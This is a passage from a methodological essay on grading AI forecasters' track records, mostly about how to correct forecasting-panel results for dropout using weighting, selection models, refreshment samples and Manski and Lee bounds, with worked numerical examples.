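A complete, dated list stops forecasters from forgetting their misses, but it can't include predictions they decided not to publish. In 2018, Brooks nearly predicted that Bitcoin, then worth about $14,000, would fall to $200, but he sensibly left it out because he had no expertise in the subject. Forecasters rarely disclose such decisions. An outsider who makes the list afterwards has even more freedom to choose what to include. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 165-page essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It finds three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge, but choosing a different eight might have changed the result.

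Numerical probabilities show how confident a forecaster was. If "high confidence" meant 95 per cent, Marcus should have expected about 16 hits out of 17, and if it meant 80 per cent, about 14. But forecasters who give probabilities can still choose easy questions, and a short list is a weak test of calibration. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives about an 80 per cent chance that AI will be able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance for each of five harder ones. Even if the 80 per cent figures are right and the tasks are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that AI will manage all five easier tasks, and about a one-in-four chance that it will manage three or fewer. A survey that puts the same questions to many people, such as the one behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, at least shows whether others found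 them easy.

Setting rules in advance for judging a prediction prevents people from reading it generously afterwards, but only for outcomes that somebody foresaw. In 2018, few people discussing driverless taxis would have written a rule about remote staff who advise a car when its software can't decide what to do. Precise rules can also settle a question in a way that misses its point. For example, a correct proof might not count because the rules require a particular institute to recognise it.

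An independent grader has less reason to be generous, but independent graders can still disagree. The two groups of volunteers who graded Kurzweil differed by 12 percentage points. A hostile grader can also select misses as easily as a friendly one selects hits. AI models can grade thousands of claims cheaply, but they make errors too. The outsider who graded Kokotajlo's post also had it graded by o3-mini, an early 2025 model without web access. The model's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it even graded a prediction about 2030. Current models would probably do much better. On the independent *AI 2027 Tracker*, AI agents collect the evidence and a person approves every change of verdict.

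A forecaster's record can meet all four conditions and still mislead readers who heard about it only because it turned out well. Mutual fund researchers have avoided this problem by choosing which funds to study before measuring their returns. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1995) tracked every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and calculated returns even for those that later merged into others. For AI, a researcher could list everyone who published a prediction in a particular year and grade them all, including those who have since stopped making predictions.

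## Weights, selection models and new recruits as corrections for dropout

Nobody has a complete list of public predictions, but a panel's organisers know everyone who answered the first wave and have the early forecasts of those who later left. They can use these records to check whether the panel lost a particular kind of forecaster and to estimate how it would have scored if everyone had stayed.

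Suppose 100 people join a panel. In the first wave, the better half average a Brier score of 0.15 and the worse half 0.25, so the panel averages 0.20. For the second wave, 40 of the better half and 20 of the worse half return, and they average 0.16 and 0.26. The 60 survivors average 0.193, which looks like a small improvement on 0.20, although both groups did worse than before.

### Comparing leavers with stayers

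The usual check compares the first-wave scores of people who later left with those of people who stayed:

S_i1 = a + b L_i + c X_i + e_i

S_i1 is person i's first-wave score, and L_i equals 1 if that person later left and 0 otherwise. X_i covers recorded traits such as field, and e_i is the residual. The coefficient b is the extra error of future leavers while they were still on the panel. The economists Becketti, Gould, Lillard and Welch used this test in 1988 on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey of US households. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 1989 the survey had lost nearly half of the people who joined it in 1968.

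In the example, ten leavers come from the better half and 30 from the worse. If leavers and stayers within each half scored alike in the first wave, the leavers averaged 0.225 and the stayers 0.183, so b is 0.042. With a standard deviation of 0.06 between people, that gap is more than three standard errors. A test on a small panel could easily miss it. With seven leavers and seven stayers, as among the XPT's experts on biological risk, even a gap of 0.06 would not quite be significant.

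Deng and colleagues stress that a panel's own data cannot show whether dropout has biased its results, because the data lack the answers that dropouts would have given. Field experiments have the same problem. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022) found no consensus on how to test for attrition bias and showed that the most common test does not, in general, establish whether an experiment's comparison is valid. Equal dropout rates, for example, do not guarantee a valid comparison. If an experiment on forecasting training loses ten people from each group, but the trained group loses its weakest forecasters and the untrained group its strongest, training will look more useful than it is.

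Forecasting panels have one advantage over household surveys. Organisers can keep scoring forecasts from people who have left as questions resolve, whereas researchers learn nothing more about a household's income after it leaves.

The comparison is fair only between forecasts from the same wave. Suppose two people gave an event a 30 per cent chance in 2025. One left, and the other raised the figure to 80 per cent after news in 2026. If the event happens, the leaver's forecast scores 0.49 and the stayer's latest one scores 0.04, but their 2025 forecasts were equally good. Organisers also should not treat the leaver's 30 per cent as a current opinion, because, as Deng and colleagues note, carrying people's last answers forward can cause substantial bias.

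### Weighting the people who stayed

Inverse-probability weighting counts each person who stayed by one over their estimated chance of staying:

estimated average = (1/N) × Σ S_i / p_i

The sum covers everyone who stayed, N is the size of the original panel, and p_i is person i's chance of staying. In the example, p is 0.8 for the better half and 0.4 for the worse half, so the weights are 1.25 and 2.5. The estimate is

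(40 × 1.25 × 0.16 + 20 × 2.5 × 0.26) / 100 = 0.21

Weighting restores the panel's original mix, and the estimate now shows the decline of 0.01 that was missing from the survivors' average. Raking for nonresponse works similarly but adjusts the sample to match totals for an outside population. Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt showed in 1998 that analysts can base such weights on earlier values of the outcome they are studying, such as past scores in a forecasting panel.

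The method assumes that scores are missing at random, which here means that the ten leavers from the better half would have averaged 0.16 in the second wave and the 30 from the worse half 0.26. If those 30 had become discouraged and would have averaged 0.30, the true figure is 0.222, and weighting removes only part of the bias. If they were busy researchers who would have averaged 0.20, the true figure is 0.192, so the unweighted 0.193 was almost exactly right and weighting made the estimate worse.

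*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey in which weighting increased the error. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults to answer questions about work during the 2020 lockdown, and it could look up the jobs and earnings of everyone it invited, including those who never answered. Among people offered the largest rewards, the rate of job loss for respondents was 2.1 percentage points above the true rate. After weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling, the error grew to 4.6 points. A forecasting panel probably has better data for weighting, since past accuracy should predict future accuracy better than age or schooling predicts job loss.

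Past accuracy is still a noisy guide to skill. Suppose that 50 of the 100 are truly strong forecasters and 50 are weak, with second-wave averages of 0.16 and 0.26, and that skill determines who stays, with 80 per cent of the strong and 40 per cent of the weak remaining. Suppose also that luck in the first wave puts one person in five in the wrong half. Of the apparently better half, 36 stay and average 0.171. Of the apparently worse half, 24 stay and average 0.227. Weighting by these halves gives 0.199, while the right answer is 0.21, so weighting removes only a third of the bias. Waiting for more first-wave questions to resolve would sort people more accurately and improve the weights.

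Very large weights cause a different problem. If only two of the worse half had returned, each would have a weight of 25, and one lucky score could move the whole panel's average. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With the original weights, the 60 survivors give about as much precision as 53 equally weighted people. If 40 had returned from the better half and only two from the worse, the 42 survivors would give less precision than eight. Analysts often cap the weights to limit this loss, but capping brings back some of the bias. If the two from the worse half still averaged 0.26, a cap of 5 would give an estimate of 0.177, compared with 0.165 without weights and 0.21 with the full weights. If nobody from the worse half had returned, weighting could not have represented that half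 at all.

Estimating p_i requires traits that predict who stays. Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, in *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, identify past participation as a very important predictor, so a forecasting panel could use missed waves along with earlier scores. A trait that predicts staying but is unrelated to accuracy is best left out, because it makes the weights more uneven without removing any bias.

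### Modelling who stays

A selection model drops the assumption that scores are missing at random. It consists of one equation for the score and another for staying, and it lets the unexplained parts of the two be correlated. DiNardo, McCrary and Sanbonmatsu (2006), in *Constructive Proposals for Dealing with Attrition*, set out a standard version, which for a forecasting panel becomes

S_i = α + βX_i + u_i

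R*_i = γ + δX_i + πZ_i + v_i

R*_i is person i's inclination to stay, and the person stays if R*_i is zero or more. X_i covers recorded traits, including earlier scores, and Z_i is something that affects staying but not accuracy. The residuals u_i and v_i cover everything else. Analysts usually assume that u_i and v_i are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that v_i has a standard deviation of 1. A higher Brier score is worse, so ρ is negative if people who are about to do badly tend to leave.

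Among people who stay, the average score is then

E[S_i | stayed] = α + βX_i + ρσ λ(c_i), where λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c)

Here c_i is γ + δX_i + πZ_i, σ is the standard deviation of u_i, Φ(c_i) is the chance of staying, and φ(c_i) is the height of the normal curve at c_i. The last term, ρσ λ(c_i), is the selection bias. It is larger where fewer people stay, because λ rises from 0.35 when the chance of staying is 80 per cent to 0.97 when it is 40 per cent.

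In James Heckman's two-step method from 1979, the analyst first estimates each person's chance of staying and calculates λ, then regresses the observed scores on X and λ to estimate α, β and ρσ. Predicting scores without the λ term gives an estimate for the whole panel, including those who left. That same year, Jerry Hausman and David Wise applied a similar model to attrition.

The example shows why Z is necessary. Suppose only the first-wave result affects staying. The analyst sees two averages, 0.16 and 0.26, but has three unknowns: the true average of each half and ρσ. If ρσ is zero, the true averages are the observed ones and the panel's average is 0.21. If ρσ is −0.05, the true averages are 0.178 and 0.308 and the panel's average is 0.243. Both solutions fit the data perfectly. With a trait that takes many values, an analyst could get a single answer by assuming that scores are linear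 in the trait while λ is not, but that answer would depend on the exact shape of the normal distribution.

Now suppose the organisers offer a random half of a different panel a bonus for returning. Without the bonus, 50 per cent return and average 0.18. With it, 80 per cent return and average 0.19. The two groups were alike before the offer, so they share the same true average A:

0.18 = A + 0.80ρσ

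0.19 = A + 0.35ρσ

Solving these gives a ρσ of about −0.022 and an A of 0.198. The people who returned only because of the bonus must have averaged (0.80 × 0.19 − 0.50 × 0.18) / 0.30, or 0.207, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the 20 per cent who left despite the bonus, the model implies an average of 0.229. There are no data on these people, so that figure depends on the assumption of normality.

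Finding a suitable Z without randomising is difficult. Wagner and colleagues report that members of the US Health and Retirement Study who had named a friend or relative as a contact were more likely to respond to the next survey, by 18.5 percentage points in 2018 and 28.1 in 2022. Naming a contact would therefore be useful for estimating weights, but it could not serve as Z, because a forecaster who takes the trouble to name one may also take more trouble over forecasts.

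### Do payments and reminders affect only who stays?

DiNardo and colleagues recommend building Z into a study by randomising how hard organisers try to reach people. They tested the idea on Moving to Opportunity, a US housing experiment that in effect randomly assigned 30 per cent of participants to more intensive follow-up. Official records covered everyone for some outcomes, so the researchers could compare the corrected estimates with the truth. The bias was small, but they reported difficulties in correcting for it even under such favourable conditions.

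The Norwegian survey randomly assigned people a chance of between zero and 10 per cent of winning a card worth $110. The share who took part rose from 45.7 per cent with no reward to 51.6 per cent with the highest rewards. If the people who took part were no different from those who didn't, the groups should have given similar answers. Instead, 7.5 per cent of participants with no reward had applied for unemployment benefit, compared with 10.4 per cent of those with the highest rewards. An AI panel could run the same test by comparing average forecasts across payment groups, without waiting for any question to resolve.

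Higher payments also made the Norwegian sample less representative. Before the lockdown, participants offered no reward had earned 18 per cent more than the population, and those offered the highest rewards had earned 30 per cent more. Dutz and colleagues found that reminders changed the mix of participants in the opposite direction. They attribute this to a difference between two groups, people who saw the invitation but declined because the reward was too small and people who never saw it. A standard selection model has only one term for a person's inclination to stay, v_i, so it cannot represent both groups. When Dutz and colleagues modelled the two separately, their estimates came closer to the official records than those of existing methods.

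AI panels probably lose some people who decline and others who never see the invitation. An engineer at a leading laboratory may decide that $167 is not worth an evening, while an academic's spam filter may catch the invitation. A larger payment would bring back some of the engineers, and a reminder would bring back some of the academics. If the two groups differ in accuracy, the analyst can learn little about one from the other.

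A payment is a valid Z only if it does not itself affect accuracy. In the Norwegian survey, 98 per cent of answers about applying for unemployment benefit matched official records, and this share barely varied with the reward. Remembering whether you applied for benefits takes little effort. But effort improves forecasts, and someone who expects more money may spend longer on them.

Even a small effect of this kind matters. Suppose the bonus in the example improved everyone's score by 0.01. Without the extra effort, the bonus group would have averaged 0.20, and the same two equations would give 0.216 for the whole panel instead of 0.198. The true selection bias would be twice the analyst's estimate.

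Organisers could use surprise bonuses to test whether payment increases effort. They would offer a random half of the panel a bonus before the survey, then give the same bonus to a random half of the other participants once they had started. Those participants would all have joined without expecting a bonus, so a difference in accuracy between those who got the surprise and those who didn't would show the effect of payment on effort. People offered the bonus in advance and people surprised with it would be working for the same pay, so a difference between them would reflect who chose to take part.

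With a standard deviation of 0.06 between people, reliably detecting an effort effect of 0.01 would take about 560 people in each group. In this design, LEAP's public sample of about 1,400 would provide only about 350 people who got the surprise and 350 who got nothing, and its 339 experts would provide far fewer. The public sample would be large enough if the organisers dropped the advance offer and surprised a random half of it, but that would measure only the effect on effort. The organisers already look at how long people take and how much they write, which could give an earlier indication. LEAP's accuracy prizes would be unsuitable as Z, because they are meant to change effort.

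A cheaper correction uses ordinary reminders. In *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup*, Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024) compare people who answer straight away with people who answer only after a reminder, and extend the difference to those who never answer. In a survey of undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, this reduced the estimated gap between men and women in plans to become entrepreneurs from 21 to 19 percentage points. If organisers send several reminders, analysts can check whether the pattern among the earliest respondents predicts the answers of later ones.

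However, the method assumes that people would give the same answer whenever they responded. That may be true of career plans, but it is not true of forecasts about fast-moving technology. Late respondents to LEAP's eighth wave could use the result that METR published while the survey was open. They would look skilled, and the method would wrongly imply that people who never answered were even better forecasters. Harris and colleagues add that a rapid series of reminders may annoy people into giving careless answers.

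### Testing the panel against new recruits

A refreshment sample is a new random sample from the panel's original population that answers the same questions as the panel in a later wave. Hirano, Imbens and colleagues showed in *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (1998) that such a sample lets analysts estimate how dropout depends on the missing answers, without strong assumptions about the shape of any distribution.

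In the 100-person example, a score below 0.20 counts as good. In the second wave, 32 of the 40 people who returned from the better half have good scores, as do ten of the 20 from the worse half. That is 70 per cent of the stayers, or 65 per cent after weighting. If only 53 per cent of a large refreshment sample have good scores on the same questions, and these recruits resemble the original 100, then 53 of the 100 would have had good scores. The stayers account for 42 of those, so only 11 of the 40 leavers would have had good scores, not the 23 that weighting implied.

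The recruits have no first-wave scores, so they can't show how those 11 people were divided between the two halves. Hirano and colleagues add one assumption:

ln(odds of staying) = a + bY₁ + cY₂

Y₁ is 1 for a good first-wave score, and Y₂ is 1 for a good second-wave score, including one a leaver would have earned. The equation has no term for the combination of Y₁ and Y₂, so a good second-wave score must multiply the odds of staying by the same factor in both halves. Only one division of the 11 meets this condition.

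| First wave | Stayed, good second score | Stayed, poor second score | Left, would have scored well | Left, would have scored poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better half | 32 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Worse half | 10 | 10 | 6 | 24 |

In the better half, the odds of staying are 32 to 5 for people with good second-wave scores, four times the odds of 8 to 5 for the rest. In the worse half, the odds are 10 to 6 and 10 to 24, again a factor of four.

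If c is zero, only the first-wave score affects staying, and the scores are missing at random. If b is zero, only the second-wave score matters, as in Hausman and Wise's model. An analyst has to choose between these assumptions unless there are new recruits, which make it possible to estimate both b and c.

Deng and colleagues compared the three approaches on simulated panels of 10,000 people with 5,000 recruits, in which both answers affected whether people stayed. One coefficient describing the second-wave answers had a true value of 0.30. Hirano and colleagues' model gave 0.30 on average, Hausman and Wise's gave 0.44, and the missing-at-random model gave 0.54. But when the combination of the two answers also affected whether people stayed, the estimate from Hirano and colleagues' model fell to 0.14. Deng and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with several plausible values for the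 combination term to see how much the results change.

AI panels are much smaller. With 100 recruits, the 53 per cent would have a standard error of 5 points, so a true figure of 60 per cent would not be surprising. Recruiting 100 people would take more than 1,400 invitations at the 7 per cent response rate of LEAP's experts.

The recruits must come from the population that the panel started with. If LEAP drew new computer scientists from authors who became prominent in 2026, the comparison would mix the effects of dropout with changes in the field. LEAP also cannot recruit the experts on its original lists who did not respond, because they have already shown that they differ from the people who joined. A new panel could avoid this problem by setting aside a random fifth of its list at the start and inviting those people a year later.

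People may get better at forecasting with practice, a complication that matters less in surveys about income or voting. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, newcomers' inflation histograms were less accurate than those of established members. Suppose the 100 original members would have averaged 0.21 in the second wave if all had stayed, while otherwise identical recruits average 0.22 because they are new to forecasting. If the 60 members who stayed average 0.193, an analyst who ignores practice would conclude that the 40 who left would have averaged 0.26, when the correct figure is 0.235.

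Organisers could measure the effect of practice by giving a random half of the recruits several practice rounds before the real questions. If few people left during those rounds, the difference between the two halves would show how much to adjust the comparison. If many left, attrition would bias this estimate too. A rotating panel, in which a new group starts every few months, offers another check because each wave includes people with many levels of experience.

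Panels like LEAP also have many more than two waves. Deng and colleagues extend the method to three waves and two refreshment samples, and allow for people who miss a wave and come back. *Identification and estimation of panel data models with attrition using refreshment samples* (Hoonhout, 2011) extends it to any number of waves. Recruiting new people for every wave of a monthly survey would be expensive, so organisers might do it once a year and repeat some earlier questions at the same time.

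### Combining forecasts when the panel changes

A reader who only wants the best forecast from a panel may not care how accurate its original members would have been. Capistrán and Timmermann studied how to combine forecasts when people keep entering and leaving the panel. The simplest method is to average whatever forecasts are available. In theory, an analyst can do better by using past outcomes to estimate how much weight to give each person, but this requires a period in which the same people all made forecasts.

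One solution is to fill in the missing forecasts of people who leave and later return. Capistrán and Timmermann assume that each person's forecasts consist of a slowly drifting level plus noise. The EM algorithm starts with a guess about the size of the drift and the noise, uses it to estimate the missing levels, re-estimates the drift and noise from the completed series, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change. The analyst can then estimate everyone's weight by regression on the completed panel.

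A much simpler method corrects the average itself:

adjusted forecast = α + β × average forecast

The analyst estimates α and β from past averages and outcomes. Suppose a panel's average forecasts of three benchmark scores were 40, 48 and 56, and the actual scores were 50, 60 and 70. Then α is 0 and β is 1.25, and an average forecast of 64 becomes 80. This bias-adjusted average uses everyone's forecasts and requires estimating only α and β, however many people are on the panel.

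Capistrán and Timmermann compared the methods in simulations that copied the way people come and go in the US survey. Regular members had an 84 per cent chance of answering the next round if they had answered the current one, but only a 41 per cent chance if they had missed it. Methods that estimated a weight for each person without back-filling had to discard many forecasts, and could not be used in about a third of the periods because too few people had overlapping records. Back-filling gave small gains over the simple average in six of the seven experiments, but the bias-adjusted average did better overall.

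On real forecasts of 14 US economic variables, back-filling did worse than the simple average. A version of the bias adjustment that corrected only when past data clearly supported it beat the simple average for close to half of the variables, including consumer prices and unemployment. It helped most where the panel's average had been strongly biased. For the other variables the simple average was hard to beat, which is a reason to be wary of elaborate methods on small AI panels.

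The bias adjustment assumes that the panel's bias will continue, but dropout can change it. Suppose half of a panel always forecasts AI progress 10 points too low and the other half is accurate. The average is 5 points too low, so the analyst adds 5. If the half that forecasts too low then leaves, the average becomes accurate and the adjustment makes it 5 points too high. Two estimates from a handful of resolved AI questions would also be very uncertain, especially if the questions all came from the same period of rapid progress.

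Capistrán and Timmermann also checked whether past accuracy predicted who left the US survey. Among people with at least ten forecasts, for many of the variables, those who had taken part longer were less likely to leave. Past error significantly predicted leaving for only a few variables, and often the more accurate people were more likely to leave. But Clements found that leavers were worse at forecasting current GDP growth. The two results are compatible because Clements looked at final forecasts and included people with short records, while Capistrán and Timmermann looked at whole records of at least ten forecasts. Careless newcomers who soon quit would therefore appear only in Clements's results.

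### Corrections for AI panels

LEAP had lost up to a third of its first-wave participants by the eighth wave, which is normal for such a demanding survey. Deng and colleagues mention a monthly panel of US voters that lost 36 per cent in less than a year during the 2008 election cycle. Weighting is the most practical correction for LEAP now. Few of its questions have resolved, so its organisers can't yet base weights on accuracy, but they could use first-wave forecasts. If people who expected AI to have little impact were more likely to leave, giving extra weight to those with that view who stayed would bring the matched panel closer to the original mix of views.

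Outsiders could do this only if the institute published a file with a code for each person, their field, the waves they answered and their forecasts in each. Experts in a small field might be recognisable from it. A safer minimum would be a table for each wave showing the number of leavers and stayers in each field and each group's median first-wave forecasts. Once questions resolve, the institute could add each group's average score, using only forecasts from the same wave.

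Multiple imputation would let the institute use confidential data on recruits without releasing it. The organisers would use the recruits to model the missing answers, then publish several copies of the panel, each with different plausible values filled in. Outsiders would analyse every copy and combine the results, and the spread between copies would show how uncertain the filled-in answers were. Deng and colleagues found that the usual formula errs on the cautious side, overstating the uncertainty, when the published copies leave out the recruits. In their simulations, some intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so 99 per cent of the time.

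The XPT ended in 2022, so its organisers can no longer randomise payments or add recruits who know only what participants knew then. But if they published everyone's opening forecasts and marked who finished, outsiders could test whether weaker forecasters were more likely to drop out. Only seven of the 14 biological-risk experts finished, which is too few for any weighting scheme to correct much, so reporting a range of possible values is more honest than reporting a corrected estimate.

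Open platforms such as Metaculus have no fixed membership, and someone who has been silent for a year may still return. Because these platforms are large, they can randomly vary reminder emails among thousands of users at almost no cost. A reminder could also prompt people to update old forecasts, which would improve their accuracy. The analysis should therefore use only each person's first forecast on a new question and compare it with other forecasts made at the same time. The platform would need to publish who received a reminder, including those who never responded.

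One-off surveys of AI researchers have no earlier wave to base weights on. Their organisers could randomise payments or use Harris and colleagues' method, which requires knowing how many invitations each person received before answering. They would also need to publish the date of each answer, so that analysts could check whether late respondents thought differently or had simply seen more news.

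## Bounds when the reasons for leaving are unknown

Weighting and selection models give a single estimate for the whole panel, but they require an assumption about why people left. The economist Charles Manski proposed assuming nothing about the missing scores except the range they must fall in. This gives bounds, the lowest and highest values that the panel's average could take. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that analysts can bound a population's statistics this way even when nonresponse prevents them from calculating exact figures.

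If a share s of the panel stayed and averaged m, and the leavers' average must lie between L and H, then

s × m + (1 − s) × L ≤ average for everyone ≤ s × m + (1 − s) × H

In the panel of 100 forecasters, 60 stayed and averaged a Brier score of 0.193. Brier scores range from 0 to 1, so the average for all 100 lies between 0.116 and 0.516. The lower bound would require all 40 leavers to forecast perfectly, and the upper bound would require them to be completely certain and wrong on every question. A panel of 10,000 with the same dropout rate would have bounds just as wide, because the width depends only on the share of forecasters missing and the range of possible scores.

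If we assume, more realistically, that the leavers would have averaged between 0.10 and 0.35, the bounds on the whole group's average narrow considerably, to 0.156 and 0.256. The range assumed for the leavers is still cautious, because always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25 and an average over 40 people varies much less than one person's score.

Someone who needs a single figure can use the midpoint, 0.206, which is off by at most 0.05. The stayers' average, 0.193, could be off by as much as 0.063. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, recommend midpoints because no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error.

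### Bounds for a median

Some forecasts, such as the year AGI will arrive, have no natural limits. A single missing answer of the year 10,000 could move the average by decades, so worst-case bounds on the average are useless. Bounds on the median are still useful. If all 40 leavers would have given later dates than everyone who stayed, the median for all 100 would be about the 50th of the 60 answers received, counting from the earliest, and if they would all have given earlier dates, it would be about the 10th.

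When a third of a panel has left, these limits are the quartiles of the remaining answers. LEAP's matched panel kept roughly two thirds or more of its first-wave participants, so the original panel's median on a question would fall roughly within the middle half of the matched panel's answers. Once half the answers are missing, as with the XPT's biological-risk experts, the original median could be any value.

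### The tipping point

Often people only want to know whether one group is more accurate than another. Suppose a rival group lost nobody and averages 0.21. The 100 forecasters would match it if their leavers averaged

(0.21 − 0.116) / 0.4 = 0.235

The panel is more accurate than its rival if the leavers would have scored below the tipping point of 0.235, and less accurate if they would have scored above it.

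The leavers' earlier scores help show which is more likely. In the first wave, they averaged 0.042 worse than the stayers. If that gap had stayed the same, the leavers would have averaged 0.235 in the second wave and the panel's lead would have disappeared, which is why the weighted estimate for the panel was also 0.21. The stayers' lead of 0.017 is therefore not evidence that the original panel was better.

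If the rival scored 0.23, the tipping point would be 0.285. The leavers would have to be more than twice as far behind as before, and worse than someone who always answered 50 per cent. That could happen if most of them confidently forecast slow progress in AI and several breakthroughs followed.

The tipping point also depends heavily on how many people left. If 90 of the 100 had stayed and averaged 0.193, the ten who left would have needed to average 0.36 for the panel to match the rival's 0.21.

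### Overlapping bounds in a ranking

Rival groups usually lose members too. Suppose panel A is the original 100, and panel B kept 80 of its 100 members, with those 80 averaging 0.21. If leavers from either panel could average anything from 0.10 to 0.35, A's bounds are 0.156 to 0.256 and B's are 0.188 to 0.238. Because the bounds overlap, we can't tell from the scores alone which panel is better. The panels may still differ, with A ahead by as much as 0.082 or behind by as much as 0.068.

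The bounds can still settle part of a ranking. If panel C's bounds are 0.27 to 0.29, it comes last whatever the missing scores were. An accurate table would rank C third and leave the order of A and B open.

Overlapping bounds can also exaggerate the doubt about which panel is better, because in A's worst case its leavers are terrible forecasters and B's are excellent. If similar people leave both panels, it is more reasonable to assume that leavers score worse than stayers by the same amount, d, in each. A's full average is then 0.193 + 0.4d and B's is 0.21 + 0.2d. A is ahead unless d is more than 0.085, about twice the gap between leavers and stayers in A's first wave.

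### Randomised groups that lose different shares of members

Much narrower bounds are possible when organisers assign people to groups at random. Lee (2008) developed them in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study how the Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, affected wages. Researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the training affected who was employed.

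Suppose a tournament randomly assigns 100 people to training and 100 to no training. All the untrained people finish. Twenty of them score 0.10, 20 score 0.15, and so on up to 0.30, for an average of 0.20. The training is tedious, so only 80 of the trained people finish, and they average 0.17. Training seems to improve scores by 0.03, but the 20 who quit may have been the weakest forecasters.

Because the assignment was random, the untrained group should contain about 20 people who would have quit if they had received the training. Nobody can identify them, but at the extremes they are either the worst 20 forecasters in the group or the best 20. The untrained group averages 0.175 without the worst 20 and 0.225 without the best 20, so training helped by between 0.005 and 0.055.

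In general, the analyst trims the group with the higher finishing rate by

(higher finishing rate − lower finishing rate) / higher finishing rate

The width of the bounds therefore depends on the difference between the two rates, and heavy dropout does little harm if it is equal in both groups. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54 per cent of people, but Lee's bounds on the wage effect were 4.2 to 4.3 per cent. After four years, Lee could still rule out effects below −3.7 per cent or above 11.2 per cent, allowing for sampling error. The worst-case bounds then were −75 to 80 per cent.

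To get these narrow bounds, Lee's method assumes that the training can't drive some people away while persuading others to stay. The bounds also apply only to people who would have finished in either group, not to those the training drove away.

### A worked case from October 2026

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested whether teaching people the persuasion strategies common in misinformation helps them recognise false claims. They randomly assigned US adults to receive one of four briefings or none. Participants then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The main outcome was each person's average rating of true claims minus their average rating of false ones.

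The full briefing took longer, and only 145 of the 169 people assigned to it finished, compared with 155 of the 169 who got no briefing. Those who finished it may have been more patient or motivated, which could have made the briefing look more effective than it was. Their average gap between true and false claims was 2.28 points, 0.23 more than the 2.05 without a briefing.

Guo and colleagues assumed that a briefing might discourage people from finishing but would never encourage them to. To adjust for the difference in finishing rates, they removed ten of the 155 people who had no briefing. Removing the ten with the largest gaps raised the estimated benefit to 0.43, and removing the ten with the smallest lowered it to 0.05. If the assumption holds, dropout alone cannot explain why the briefed group did better.

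Chance might still explain the difference. With sampling error included, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the bounds ran from −0.28 to 0.76, which includes zero, and the original difference of 0.23 was not statistically significant either. Bounds deal only with missing people and don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small sample.

Without the one-direction assumption, the range would be wider. Lee describes a method by Zhang and Rubin that drops the assumption and trims both groups. It works only if the two finishing rates add up to more than 100 per cent. Here it would trim up to 24 of the 155 people without a briefing and 14 of the 145 with one. Worst-case bounds, which cover everyone who started, would run from about −1.3 to 1.4, because one person's gap can be anything from −6 to 6.

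Background information can narrow trimming bounds. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (Samii, Wang and Zhou, 2025) offers a machine-learning method for using many traits at once. Guo and colleagues could not use demographic data to narrow their bounds because 86 of the 91 people who dropped out had formally withdrawn through the recruitment site Prolific, which hides the details of anyone who does so. A forecasting tournament could avoid this problem by recording traits and test scores at entry.

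### Which forecasting comparisons can use trimming

Trimming suits tournaments that randomly assign training, as the Good Judgment Project did. It can also be used when people are randomly assigned to teams, but the one-direction assumption is harder to defend there because teammates might keep one person interested and annoy another into leaving. Trimming both groups would be safer in that case.

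The method does not work for comparing experts with superforecasters. In the XPT's survey on biological risk, 82 per cent of the superforecasters finished but only half of the experts did, so the formula would trim 39 per cent of the superforecasters who finished. The result would be meaningless, because trimming assumes that both groups started with the same mix of people, and people were not randomly assigned to be experts or superforecasters. We cannot define which superforecasters would have dropped out if they had been biologists instead. Analysts should calculate separate worst-case bounds for each group.

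### Are bounds too wide to use?

Worst-case bounds can look absurdly wide. Dominitz and Manski calculate them for a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from summer 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, or about 1.4 per cent. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4 per cent preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. If the other 98.6 per cent of the voters called could have any preference, the estimate becomes 50.1 per cent, plus or minus 49.3 points.

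Assumptions about the people who did not respond can narrow the worst-case bounds. If between 30 and 70 per cent of them preferred Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If his support among them was up to 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate is 49.5 per cent with a margin of 5.1 points. Readers can see how much each assumption changes the result and reject those they find implausible. The conventional margin of 2.5 points also depends on the assumption that respondents and nonrespondents have the same preferences, but newspapers rarely mention it.

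The same approach works for the 100 forecasters.

| Assumption about the 40 leavers | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|
| Their average could be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.116 to 0.516 |
| Their average is between 0.10 and 0.35 | 0.156 to 0.256 |
| The ten from the better half average 0.10 to 0.25, and the 30 from the worse half 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.171 to 0.246 |
| They are no better than the stayers, and at most 0.08 worse | 0.193 to 0.225 |

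The first-wave results narrow the bounds in the third row only because the analyst assumes a different range for each half. Dominitz and Manski stress that background data cannot narrow the bounds if the analyst assumes nothing about the people who are missing. Weighting also requires an assumption about them, and a much stronger one than any in the table.

Wide bounds can also be useful in themselves. If a modest assumption about the forecasters who left would reverse a headline claim that one group forecasts AI better than another, readers should know that before they decide whom to trust.

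### How large attrition bias was in ten school trials

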